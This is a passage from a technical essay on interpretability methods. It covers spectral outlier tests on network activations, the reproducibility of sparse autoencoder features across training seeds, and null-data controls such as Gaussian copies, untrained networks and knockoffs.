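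A uniformly random shuffle keeps only a matrix's values, so outliers that persist from shuffle to shuffle must come from those values. The most likely source is extreme weights. In a 784-by-200 matrix like the network's first layer, a single entry about 20 times the typical size produces an outlier wherever the shuffle puts it. Prakash and Martin argue that traps are more complex than a few large weights, because many traps survived when the largest weights were set to zero. But if the weights have a long tail, large ones remain after the first few dozen are removed, so traps could survive without any shared structure.

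The traps nonetheless affected the network. When Prakash and Martin removed them during further training, accuracy on new images rose from 50.3% to 64.5%. Further training alone gave 50.8%, and editing the largest weights gave 58.9%. Removing a single trap sometimes helped, sometimes hurt and sometimes changed nothing. An outlier can therefore have a large and sometimes harmful effect on a network even when the rows share no direction.

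### Do outliers carry the task?

Davide Ettori takes a more favourable view of outliers in trained networks in two 2026 texts. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* describes them as "carriers of causal information", and *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* treats the bulk as noise. Ettori supports this view with two applications.

One is a compression method called RMT-KD. It keeps only the directions whose eigenvalues lie above an estimated noise edge and retrains the smaller network to imitate the previous version, layer by layer. This removed 81% of BERT-base's parameters and raised its accuracy by 1.8% on average over three tasks. The other application, EigenTrack, feeds statistics of the spectrum over a short window of recent tokens to a small classifier that predicts whether the model is making something up. For a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier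 ranks a random made-up answer above a random sound one 89% of the time, compared with 87% for the best competing method. Made-up answers tend to have spectra closer to the noise bulk.

These results show that spectra contain useful information, but not that the task needs every outlier direction. The compressed network performs well after retraining, which can move information into whichever directions remain. A fairer test would compare this network with one that keeps the same number of directions from inside the bulk and is retrained in the same way. Average accuracy is also a poor guide to rare features, which lie in the bulk and barely affect the score.

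EigenTrack needs only a reliable difference between the spectra of made-up answers and sound ones, which could come from changes in attention sinks or in the length of activations. To produce made-up answers, Ettori replaced half of the questions with ones that the accompanying text couldn't answer, so the classifier may also be responding to the mismatch between question and text.

The attention sinks, the correlation traps and the useless outliers that Demir and Doğan produced by ordinary training are all direct counterexamples to the general claim. The evidence better supports the view that an outlier in activations needs explaining, and the explanation may be a task, a mean, a sink or a single token.

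### Repairs

Centring is the easiest fix and should come first, preferably with a separate mean for each kind of text. Whitening corrects for unequal variances, but the covariance matrix has to come from a reference sample, such as a sample of ordinary tokens. If a researcher whitens a sample with its own covariance matrix, every eigenvalue becomes exactly 1, leaving nothing to test. With a reference sample, the test shows where the tokens of interest vary more than the reference tokens. Sampling error in the reference widens the bulk, so the original Marchenko-Pastur edge no longer applies.

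A researcher can also replace the theoretical edge with one computed from scrambled copies of the data. Parallel analysis, as described in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017), arranges the activations as rows of a matrix and permutes the entries of each column separately. This preserves each neuron's values but breaks the correlations between neurons. The first direction counts as real if its singular value (which is proportional to the square root of the eigenvalue) exceeds, say, the 95th percentile of the largest singular values from the permuted copies. *Selecting the number of components in PCA via random signflips* (2020) instead flips the sign of each entry at random, which keeps every entry's magnitude and position.

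The two methods preserve different properties of the data. If the scrambled copies reproduce a cause, it also raises the edge and doesn't trigger a false alarm:

| Possible cause of an outlier | Column permutation reproduces it | Sign flips reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with unequal variances | yes | yes |
| Non-zero mean | yes | no |
| One huge token, spread over many neurons | no | yes |
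| Many similar tokens, spread over many neurons | no | no |
| Correlated neurons, as in a power-law spectrum | no | no |

Sign flips therefore suit activations better, provided the researcher centres the data first. Neither method helps with power-law spectra, because the neurons really are correlated and hundreds of directions would pass the test. Only a comparison with a reference sample can show which of them are unusual.

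Whichever edge researchers use, they can easily check whether an outlier depends on a few tokens by projecting every token onto the eigenvector, deleting the ten with the largest projections and repeating the test. In a sample of a million tokens, a single token 4.7 times the typical length contributes about 4% of the variance along its direction, and deleting it removes the outlier. A model feature with a = 10s that only just reaches the threshold in the same sample also contributes about 4%, but this is spread over about 450 tokens, so deleting ten has little effect. Attention sinks would pass this check because they recur in every text, so researchers should also leave out the first token of each text.

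None of these repairs recovers a feature that is too rare for the eigenvalue test. To recover one, a researcher can average the activations on which a dictionary feature fires. This average is biased because the feature's encoder vector w determines which tokens are included. If the centred activations were Gaussian with covariance matrix S, the average over those tokens would be a multiple of Sw even if the tokens had nothing else in common. Removing the component along Sw leaves the informative part of the average.

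If the one-in-a-million feature is again in noise of equal variance, and w has a cosine of only 0.5 with v and a threshold of 5s, the dictionary feature fires on half of the model feature's 2,000 tokens and on about 570 others. The average of these activations has a component of about 5.5s at right angles to w, compared with about 1.1s for the same number of unrelated tokens, so the average clearly shows the direction that the eigenvalue test missed.

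## Must a direction that returns in every training run be real?

A rare feature often doesn't show up in the covariance of the activations, so researchers commonly test it by training a second dictionary from a different seed and looking for the same feature there. The seed sets only the random starting weights, so anything the two runs share must come from something else. Nanda used this argument in 2023, when a second seed produced nearly the same shared direction. The argument rules out an accident of one run, but the direction may still not come from a feature of the model.

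### Best matches and the chance level

A 2023 research update, *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, used an early form of the test. The researchers had six dictionaries of different sizes for a 128-neuron layer in a small language model. For each feature in a smaller dictionary, they computed the maximum cosine similarity, the highest cosine between that feature and any feature in a larger dictionary. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) credits the averaged version of this measure to Sharkey and colleagues, who defined it in 2022 to compare a learned dictionary with a known true one.

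When the researchers compared 1,024 features with a dictionary of 8,192, the scores formed two humps, one near 1 and one near 0.3. They speculated that the features in the upper hump were real. The scores in the lower hump had almost the same distribution as those of random vectors. Larger dictionaries had more features in the upper hump, but the lower hump grew faster, so the share of high-scoring features fell from over 90% in a dictionary of 256 to less than 25% in a dictionary of 4,096. The low-scoring features might have been dead, fitted to noise, or meaningful but missing from the larger dictionary. The researchers had no evidence to choose between these explanations.

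To see where a lower hump should lie, compare one feature with F random directions in d dimensions. Each cosine is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d. A Gaussian variable exceeds z standard deviations with a probability of roughly exp(−z²/2), so we expect about one of the F cosines to do so when F·exp(−z²/2) = 1. Solving for z and dividing by √d gives a best match of about

√(2 ln F / d)

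For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, the shortcut gives a chance level of 0.16. It overstates the Gaussian tail a little, and the typical value is closer to 0.14. For the 2023 comparison, with 8,192 features in 128 dimensions, an exact calculation gives about 0.32, where the lower hump was. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), Bright Liu derived the chance level from the statistics of the largest of many random cosines and matched simulated dictionaries to within 0.03%.

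Most later work counts two features as the same if their cosine is at least 0.7. In 768 dimensions, the probability that a random pair reaches that threshold is about 10⁻¹¹⁴, so chance matches are not a concern. But the threshold is very lax for features confined to a few dimensions. In a plane, two random directions reach it a quarter of the time.

### Dictionaries that differ only in their seed

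Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, applied a stricter test to larger dictionaries. They trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 features on Pythia 160M, a small open language model, using the same data in the same order. They then paired the features one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total cosine. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

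By this rule, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,000 features on the larger model Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

They also trained seven more seeds on Pythia. If every feature had a 42% chance of having a match in any other run, only about 1% would have had no match in any of the eight other runs. The actual figure was about 35%, so some features return in most runs and others in hardly any. Features that fired very rarely tended to have no match in any other run, which suggests that rare clusters may not return either. But many unmatched features fired more often than the features that all nine runs shared.

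Whether a feature counts as reproducible also depends heavily on the matching rule. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained dictionaries on images of handwritten digits. In one set-up, 48% of the features had a decoder match above 0.7 in another seed, but only 1.7% passed the rule of Paulo and Belrose.

Percentages can also mislead when features die. When Jedryszek and Crook penalised large weights in dictionaries for Pythia-70M, the strictly shared fraction of live features rose from under 2% to about 35%. But with 40 active features per token, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features alive. Much of the rise in the percentage came from this loss, since the number of shared features went from at most about 330 to about 600.

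### Ninety-six dictionaries for one layer

Estimating how often an individual feature returns takes more than two or three seeds. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active per token. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's. They call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

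About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable, and the average reappearance rate was 75%. One-to-one pairing gave almost the same matches. Across GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma 2 models, the share of unstable features ranged from 0.5% to 47%, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size.

Stable and unstable features also differ in content. A language model described the features, using "substring" for 39% of the unstable ones and 11% of the stable ones, and "phrase" for 4% of the unstable ones and 32% of the stable ones. Typical unstable features responded to words that begin with "Tor" or contain "wr", while typical stable ones responded to reflexive pronouns or constructions such as "so as to". GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone.

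Gerasimov and colleagues compared the importance of stable and unstable features by removing random sets of each from the reconstruction. They removed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are less active. Removing the unstable features barely changed the explained variance and modestly worsened GPT-2's predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. As in Nanda's removal test, though, averages over all tokens can hide the effect of features that matter only on uncommon text.

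As training increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

The most useful comparison is with a GPT-2 with random weights. Dictionaries trained on its activations had few stable features and many unstable ones across a wide range of matching thresholds. Automatic descriptions could still score well on the random network, as they did in the frozen baselines of Korznikov and colleagues, so reproducibility revealed a difference that interpretability scores would have missed. The control shows that training a dictionary on GPT-2's architecture doesn't automatically produce stable features. It can't show that each stable feature of the trained network is real, because training a language model also changes the mean and spread of its activations.

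These results are only indirect evidence about rare clusters. The unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and the stable ones on 0.44%. Even the lower average is 18 times Nanda's cutoff for a rare feature.

### A reproducible region without reproducible features

If unstable features were pure noise, their decoder vectors should scatter through the whole space. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with the effective rank, which measures how many directions a set of vectors uses about equally. They computed it from the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the decoder vectors:

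effective rank = exp( −Σ pₖ ln pₖ ), where pₖ = σₖ / Σⱼ σⱼ

The measure equals r when r singular values are equal and the rest are zero. Divided by the layer's 768 dimensions, it was 0.59 for features that reappeared in at most 1% of runs, 0.65 for those that reappeared in at most 5%, and 0.80 to 0.81 for the stable features.

Group size doesn't explain this gap, because the researchers drew equal numbers of features from every group. If they had used all of the roughly 1,600 unstable features and 8,500 stable ones, the difference in size could have produced a gap like this. In a version of the measure that uses eigenvalues, random vectors would score about 0.79 for the smaller group and 0.96 for the larger.

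The paper does not compare the groups with random vectors, but we can work out a minimum sample size. The effective rank can't exceed the number of vectors, so the stable groups' score of 0.81 requires samples of at least about 620 vectors. That many random vectors would score about 0.70, and 1,000 would score 0.87. The unstable features are therefore more concentrated than random vectors, whatever the sample size was. The stable features score about the same as 770 random vectors would.

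The concentrated region is also roughly the same in each run. The leading directions of one run's unstable features captured a second run's unstable features nearly as well as the second run's own leading directions did. A classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors worked almost as well on other runs.

A synthetic example shows that training runs can recover the same region without recovering the same features in it. The activations were built from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, 80 of them generic and 20 confined to a single plane. Dictionaries trained from different seeds recovered the 80 generic directions almost perfectly. The features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs agreed on the plane well above chance. A plane has many equally good sets of axes, and each run can learn a different one.

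None of this shows that the features share a direction. An effective rank of 0.59 corresponds to about 450 equally used directions, and effective rank would be a poor way to find a single shared one. If Nanda's rare encoder vectors are random apart from their shared direction, they would score about 0.78, compared with 0.97 for the same number of random vectors. The score would be that high even though the shared direction accounts for nearly nine tenths of their squared length. A reproducible region can also have an uninteresting cause. Gerasimov and colleagues mention one possible cause, which is that transformers use their dimensions unevenly.

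### Agreement takes longer than reconstruction

When a direction fails to reappear in another training run, the reason may be only that training stopped too early. Liu compared dictionaries trained from different seeds on a small transformer that had been trained on arithmetic modulo 113. The dictionaries' reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, when their decoder vectors still matched across seeds no better than random vectors. The average best match then kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to 0.73, or 2.4 times the chance level.

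Language models show the same delay. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference they trained on 500 million tokens. Dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens had only modestly worse reconstruction than the reference, but just 2% of their features had a strict match in it. At 50 million tokens, 29% did. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes dictionaries whose decoder similarity was within 1.5% of chance when their reconstruction appeared to have converged.

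Training time may also explain part of the disagreement between wide dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their features. On Pythia-410M, however, Liu found that dictionaries of very different widths all reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the chance level after enough training.

The opposite error is a match that appears too early. When Liu reset dead features during training, the average best match jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, well above the 0.73 that the ordinary dictionaries eventually reached. It then fell below the level of runs without resets. Liu calls this phantom consistency and attributes it to the training dynamics. It could arise, for example, from a reset rule like that of Bricken and colleagues, which copies badly reconstructed inputs into the dead features. If two runs reconstruct the same inputs badly, both will receive nearly the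 same new features, and these artifacts will match across seeds before either run has learned anything from them.

### Crowded features return more often

Training many dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of stability within a single run. They trained three seeds on Pythia-70M and called a feature stable if it had a decoder match of at least 0.7 in both other runs. The best single predictor was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a feature's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable feature, crowding ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time. The figure was 61% for firing frequency and 87% for a combination of six statistics.

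The researchers had expected the reverse, because it seemed that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave room for different choices, as in the synthetic plane. Their result may simply reflect that, in a crowded region, some vector in the other dictionary will be close by, whether or not it is the same feature.

They tested this in two ways. First, they randomly rotated the other dictionary, which preserves the angles between its features but destroys its alignment with the first dictionary. No pair then reached 0.7. When they instead labelled the best-matching features as stable, in the same proportion as before, crowding predicted the labels no better than chance. Crowding therefore predicts agreement between the actual dictionaries and isn't just a by-product of how densely each is packed.

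The second test was whether matched features fire together. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable activations, because for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct the inputs equally well while using different features. In the Pythia dictionaries, though, matched features did fire together, with a median correlation of 0.90 between their activations, compared with at most 0.03 for a feature's second-best match. The agreement was strongest in the most crowded regions.

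This study also largely left out rare clusters. Lim and colleagues required features to fire at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, which excludes any that fire less than about once in 13,000 tokens. Most of Nanda's rare features fired between once in 10,000 and once in 32,000 tokens. A cluster with aligned decoder vectors would also be extremely crowded by definition. If the same cause produced it in every run, crowding would correctly predict its return, and a rotation would destroy the match just as it does for real features.

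### What the runs have in common

Like Nanda's two runs, the runs in these experiments have nearly everything in common except their starting weights. They use the same activations, with the same mean, and the same loss. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues also presented the data in the same order in every run. Lim and colleagues think this probably made the runs easier to match. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in its public Gemma Scope collection even started from the same seed. They think this probably explains an earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers.

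Ghosh and colleagues spell out when two runs must agree. They wrote their theorem for runs with different amounts of data, but the reasoning carries over to seeds:

- Both runs minimise the same loss on the same kind of data.
- The loss on each sample approaches the average over all possible data.
- Training gets close to the minimum.
- Every minimum contains the same encoder and decoder vectors, up to their order.

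Under these conditions the two dictionaries become identical as the data grow. None of the conditions concerns what the network represents. The runs agree because the activations and the loss determine the dictionary, which can still include artifacts. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* traces two familiar errors to the loss, namely merging, where one dictionary feature stands for several true features, and splitting, where several dictionary features stand for one true feature. Changing the seed or adding data would not remove these errors.

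The last condition probably fails for the decoder vectors of Nanda's rare features. When a feature almost never fires, changing its decoder vector hardly changes the loss, so minimizing the loss barely constrains that vector.

The choice of matching rule therefore decides whether this cluster counts as reproducible. Each rare encoder vector had a cosine of about 0.95 with its group's average, and the two groups' averages had a cosine of 0.96. If the vectors are otherwise random, a typical rare feature from one seed would have a cosine of about 0.87 with a typical rare feature from the other, so nearly all would pass a threshold of 0.7. If the decoder vectors are as random as Anthropic described, their best match among 16,384 would have a cosine of about 0.09, and nearly all would fail. Under the rule used by Paulo and Belrose, which requires both the encoder and decoder vectors to match,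 the cluster would not count as reproducible.

The decoder arguably deserves more weight. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) identifies a feature's concept with its decoder vector and reports that features with more similar decoder vectors tended to have more similar descriptions (rank correlation 0.42). On that view, the two seeds had no content in common.

Features that return from every seed with matching encoder and decoder vectors may still be artifacts. This could happen with features that only reconstruct a large mean, like some that Simon and colleagues observed.

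A second training run is more informative if it changes more than the random seed. For Nanda's direction, the obvious thing to change is the common vector b, because Anthropic's explanation depends on it. If that explanation is right, fixing b at zero should weaken or change the shared direction.

### Real features that fail to return

A feature's failure to return in another training run is weak evidence that it is noise. Some of the features that Paulo and Belrose could not match across seeds had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activations with 87% accuracy. The nearest feature in the other seed had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and a vague description.

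Limited capacity can produce this pattern without any noise. Suppose a layer has 10,000 equally useful rare features and a dictionary has room for 400 of them. If each run learns a random 400, every feature returns in 4% of the other runs, and all 10,000 would be unstable by Gerasimov and colleagues' definition.

Too much capacity can also reduce agreement. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 160 features on synthetic data with 80 true directions. The average cosine between the true directions and their matches in the dictionary was 0.95, but between dictionaries trained from two seeds it was 0.77. The first score depends only on the feature matched to each true direction, while the second also counts the 80 spare features, which can differ from run to run.

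Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a prerequisite for recovering the truth. That holds for a dictionary as a whole, but an individual feature can be correct even if the dictionary's other features vary between runs. Song and colleagues want researchers to report consistency routinely, but warn that it is "not a substitute for faithfulness".

Unstable features can help reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, initialized a new dictionary with the ones that returned most often, and trained it briefly. Some of those features moved towards directions that return less often. Training would be unlikely to move features towards such directions if they were only noise.

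In their synthetic example, the researchers partly recovered the true directions that the dictionaries had missed. They selected activations on which exactly one unstable feature fired and subtracted the contributions of the stable features. Each remainder was close to one of the 20 directions in the plane, so the remainders clustered around those directions. The cluster centres matched the true directions much better than the original features did. The method requires knowing the number of true directions in advance, and putting the recovered directions back into the dictionary did not improve its reconstruction.

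## Would the same directions appear in data with nothing to find?

Retraining with a new seed leaves the activations unchanged. A more informative test keeps the training recipe but replaces the activations with null data, which contain no model features. If a cluster of rare features still forms along the same direction, the original cluster can be explained without a model feature. What null data can rule out depends on how much of the real activations they keep.

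### What each kind of null data keeps

| Null data | What they share with the real case | What the same cluster in them would show |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise with zero mean | the training procedure | training alone can align features |
| Shuffled neurons | each neuron's own distribution of values | correlations between neurons aren't needed |
| Gaussian copy | the mean and the full covariance | the mean and covariance are enough |
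| Untrained network | the text and the architecture | nothing the model learned is needed |
| Real activations with a partly frozen dictionary | everything in the activations | the frozen part didn't need to learn |

Flipping the sign of any neuron leaves independent noise statistically unchanged, so training on it would not favor any direction over its opposite, even with Adam, which treats each coordinate separately. A cluster could still form, for example if a reset rule copied the same few inputs into many features, but its direction would differ from seed to seed. The two directions in Nanda's replication had a cosine of 0.96, which rules out this origin for that cluster.

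*What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) uses shuffled neurons as a control on a network that analyses jets, the sprays of particles produced in collisions. The values of each of the layer's 128 coordinates are randomly reordered across tokens, independently of the other coordinates. The study also trains dictionaries on an untrained copy of the network. Standard quality measures didn't separate the trained network from either control. A researcher testing a cluster against null data therefore has to compare the clusters themselves: how many rare features form, how tightly their encoder vectors align, and in which direction.

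With real activations and a frozen decoder, only the encoder vectors and biases can learn. If the rare features' encoder vectors still aligned, the alignment wouldn't depend on learned decoder vectors. This would support the view that the features are useless, but it wouldn't show whether they had aligned with the mean or with a model feature, because the activations contain both.

### The Gaussian copy

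To make a Gaussian copy, a researcher estimates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the real activations, finds a matrix L with LLᵀ = Σ, and generates as many artificial activations as needed from

x = μ + Lz

where the coordinates of z are independent standard Gaussian numbers. The copy has the same mean, the same correlations between neurons and the same eigenvalues as the original. It has no rare events beyond those that any Gaussian produces. In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million feature, an encoder vector along its direction fired on about 2,000 tokens because of the feature and on about 38 by chance. In a Gaussian copy, only the 38 or so remain.

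This makes the copy the best test for a cluster caused by the mean. In the idealised calculation, the direction that fires least is −S⁻¹m, where m is the mean left after subtracting b and S is the covariance. The copy preserves both and removes the structure a rare model feature would need. The other null data are less suitable because zero-mean noise has no m, shuffling changes S, an untrained network has a different mean and covariance, and with a frozen dictionary the data still contain any model feature that exists.

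If the copy produced a cluster along the original direction, the mean and covariance would be enough to explain it. A cluster along some other direction would show that rare features tend to align on such data, but would not explain the original direction.

The absence of a cluster would be harder to interpret, partly because quiet neurons may not be Gaussian. Suppose the quiet neuron from the earlier example, which gives the encoder a steady input of −0.1, jumps to an activation of 3 on one token in 1,000. These jumps raise its standard deviation to about 0.095, so in the Gaussian copy its input is positive on about 15% of tokens and no longer works as a constant. The cluster could therefore vanish from the Gaussian copy even if Anthropic's explanation is correct. Shuffling preserves this neuron's behaviour exactly, so it makes sense to run both tests. A cluster that appeared in neither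 would depend on something that both remove, which might be a model feature or a few tokens with massive activations.

The other reason is sparsity. Gaussian data have no sparse structure for a dictionary to learn, so the same penalty can produce firing frequencies quite different from those on the real data. A researcher should at least adjust the penalty until the average number of active features matches.

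Nobody appears to have published this test for a rare-feature cluster. The closest is a side experiment in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025). It trained dictionaries on synthetic activations with known sparse structure and on Gaussian data that matched the activations' mean and standard deviation but not their correlations. At equal reconstruction quality, the dictionaries were much sparser on the structured data. The gap was smaller in the same comparison with real word vectors. The experiment measured sparsity and reconstruction, but not whether rare features aligned.

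### Untrained networks

In their main experiment, Heap and colleagues compared trained and randomised versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One randomised version had the weights from before training. Two others replaced the trained weights with Gaussian noise that matched the mean and variance of each matrix, and one of these also replaced the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input). They trained TopK dictionaries with 32 active features per token on each version. A language model described 100 features from each dictionary, then used the descriptions to judge whether marked tokens in a text activated the feature.

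Trained and randomised models often had similar scores, especially when the models were larger. A control scored much worse, at about the level of guessing. It used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred, so no token had a consistent representation.

The researchers did find a difference with a simpler statistic, which measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, while features of randomised models mostly responded to one token or a few. Reproducibility across seeds also showed a difference in the GPT-2 control of Gerasimov and colleagues.

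But even an untrained network contains something to find. If the input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is also a sparse sum, with different directions. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve the sparse structure of text this way, or even add to it. A dictionary feature that fires on one rare word could therefore correctly detect that word in both trained and untrained networks. Finding it in the untrained network would show only that the model didn't have to learn it.

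A cluster that appears only in the trained network is also weak evidence of real structure, because it could come from the different mean or covariance of that network's activations. The noise-embedding control could help because it removes the text but keeps the trained weights, including any constant offsets they add to every token. If a rare cluster still appeared in this control, those offsets would be a likely cause.

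### Decoder geometry in an untrained network

EleutherAI, a research group, trained two published sets of dictionaries with the same recipe, one on ten layers of the small language model SmolLM2-135M and the other on the same layers of a randomly initialised copy. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) compared their geometry by measuring how evenly the decoder vectors cover the space.

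Their measure uses leverage. If the unit-length decoder vectors wᵢ are the columns of a matrix W, the leverage of feature i is

hᵢ = wᵢᵀ (WWᵀ)⁻¹ wᵢ

A feature has low leverage if many others point in similar directions. The leverages always add up to the number of dimensions d. For F features, Borobia and colleagues combine them into the ratio

R = d / (F(F − d)) · (Σᵢ 1/hᵢ − F)

which equals 1 when all the leverages are equal and grows as they become uneven. Random vectors gave values of 1.0000 to 1.0005. The dictionaries for the untrained SmolLM2 gave 1.0038 to 1.0065, and those for the trained model were higher in all ten layers, with a minimum of 1.0105. Fitting a dictionary therefore doesn't by itself make the decoder vectors very uneven.

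These dictionaries have 36,864 features in 576 dimensions. If 150 of the decoder vectors were identical and the rest random, R would be about 1.007, slightly above the highest value for the untrained model. So none of the ten untrained-model dictionaries contains a group of identical decoder vectors much larger than 150.

We can infer little from the result about Nanda's kind of cluster, which was confined to the encoder vectors. A dictionary full of such features could have a ratio close to 1. Applying the eigenvalue test to the encoder vectors of the same ten pairs would take little compute and would address the question directly, though it would still cover only one pair of models. Borobia and colleagues also point out that their measure counts dead features, since a decoder vector affects the leverages whether or not its feature ever fires.

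### Real activations and random dictionary vectors

Korznikov and colleagues' baselines keep the real activations but restrict what the dictionary can learn. One freezes the decoder, another freezes the encoder, and a third, the soft-frozen decoder, lets each decoder vector move but keeps its cosine with its random starting vector at 0.8 or more. In the main experiments, they trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens.

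The interpretability score, 0.87 for the best baseline and 0.90 for the fully trained dictionary, is the accuracy with which a language model, given a description of a feature, predicts which texts activate it. The other two tests measure how well a single feature identifies a concept such as sentiment (probing), and whether swapping feature values changes one fact about a subject but leaves others alone (editing). For BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that selects the largest outputs across a batch of tokens, the averages over three seeds were:

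| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline comparisons, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, use different baselines. The frozen decoder that did best at probing was much worse at editing. The researchers drew its vectors from a Gaussian with the activations' covariance, so the vectors carried some information about the activations. Across all models and designs, the fully trained dictionaries were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. Training improves the scores, but a good score is poor evidence that a particular feature is real.

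The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random, because a vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point. For comparison, two random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen vector has practically no chance of reaching a cosine of 0.8 with a given true direction, but it can still come much closer to one than it would by chance. All the soft-frozen vectors could even have a cosine of 0.6 with the same direction, which would produce an eigenvalue of about 830 in the test on feature vectors. Completely frozen vectors would therefore be a better null for shared directions.

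The scores also provide little evidence about rare features, because Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 features for the interpretability test and excluded any that fired on fewer than one token in a million. In a separate check on the image model CLIP, they focused on features that fired less than 0.1% of the time. They examined the images that activated these features and found some clearer concepts in the trained dictionaries than in random ones at two layers, but many trained features at the other two layers were ambiguous.

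Learned features do have a clear advantage on some tasks. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaced a trained encoder of 131,072 features with a random one of the same width and similar average sparsity. On three biomedical matching tests, the learned features led by 0.10 to 0.13 in mean reciprocal rank, a score that is 1 when the correct match always comes first. The matching method gave rarer features more weight with both encoders, so rarity alone can't explain the lead.

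The comparison isn't perfectly matched. The random encoder used one threshold for all its features, so 11% of them never fired on a calibration sample.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs apply the idea of null data to individual features. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* builds an artificial partner for each dictionary feature and tests whether the original is better than its partner at predicting whether a film review is positive or negative.

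The partners must imitate the correlations between the original features, so that swapping any feature with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution unchanged. They must also carry no information about the label beyond what the originals contain. The paper treats the feature activations as Gaussian. If X is the table of centred activations, with one row per text, and Σ is their covariance, the knockoffs are

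X̃ = X(I − Σ⁻¹S) + UC

Here S is s times the identity matrix, U is fresh Gaussian noise, and C satisfies CᵀC = 2S − SΣ⁻¹S. The value of s controls how much each knockoff differs from its original.

A logistic regression then predicts the label from all the originals and knockoffs together, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. Feature j gets the statistic Wⱼ, the size of its own coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's. If the feature is irrelevant, Wⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of strongly negative values estimates how many strongly positive ones are false. The method selects every feature with Wⱼ ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest t satisfying

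(1 + number of Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

This keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected, at or below q. With q = 0.1, the method selected 129 of 512 features from a Pythia-70M dictionary, using 4,096 texts. The formula implies that at most 11 features had equally strong negative values.

The guarantee covers whether a feature helps predict sentiment, not whether the feature is real. A feature for Arabic script could be a good model feature and still be irrelevant to sentiment, so the paper goes too far when it describes the 75% of features it didn't select as noise or spurious correlations. It also interprets the most negative statistics as signs of misleading features, but irrelevant features should produce negative values under this method anyway. The guarantee is exact only if the knockoffs are built from the right distribution,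 and a Gaussian only roughly describes activations that are often exactly zero.

The test left out rare features because it used only the 512 features with the highest average activation, from a dictionary of 32,768. Including rare features would not have helped much. Assuming 20 tokens per text, a feature that fires once in 32,000 tokens would fire two or three times in the whole sample.

The method tests whether a feature adds information beyond all the others, so near-copies in a cluster that fires together would make one another look irrelevant, even if what they detect matters. They would also weaken the test for every other feature, because the paper's method limits s to twice the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. Near-copies push that eigenvalue towards zero, which makes all the knockoffs almost identical to their originals. A researcher would first have to combine the cluster into a single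 variable and choose a label related to what it might detect.
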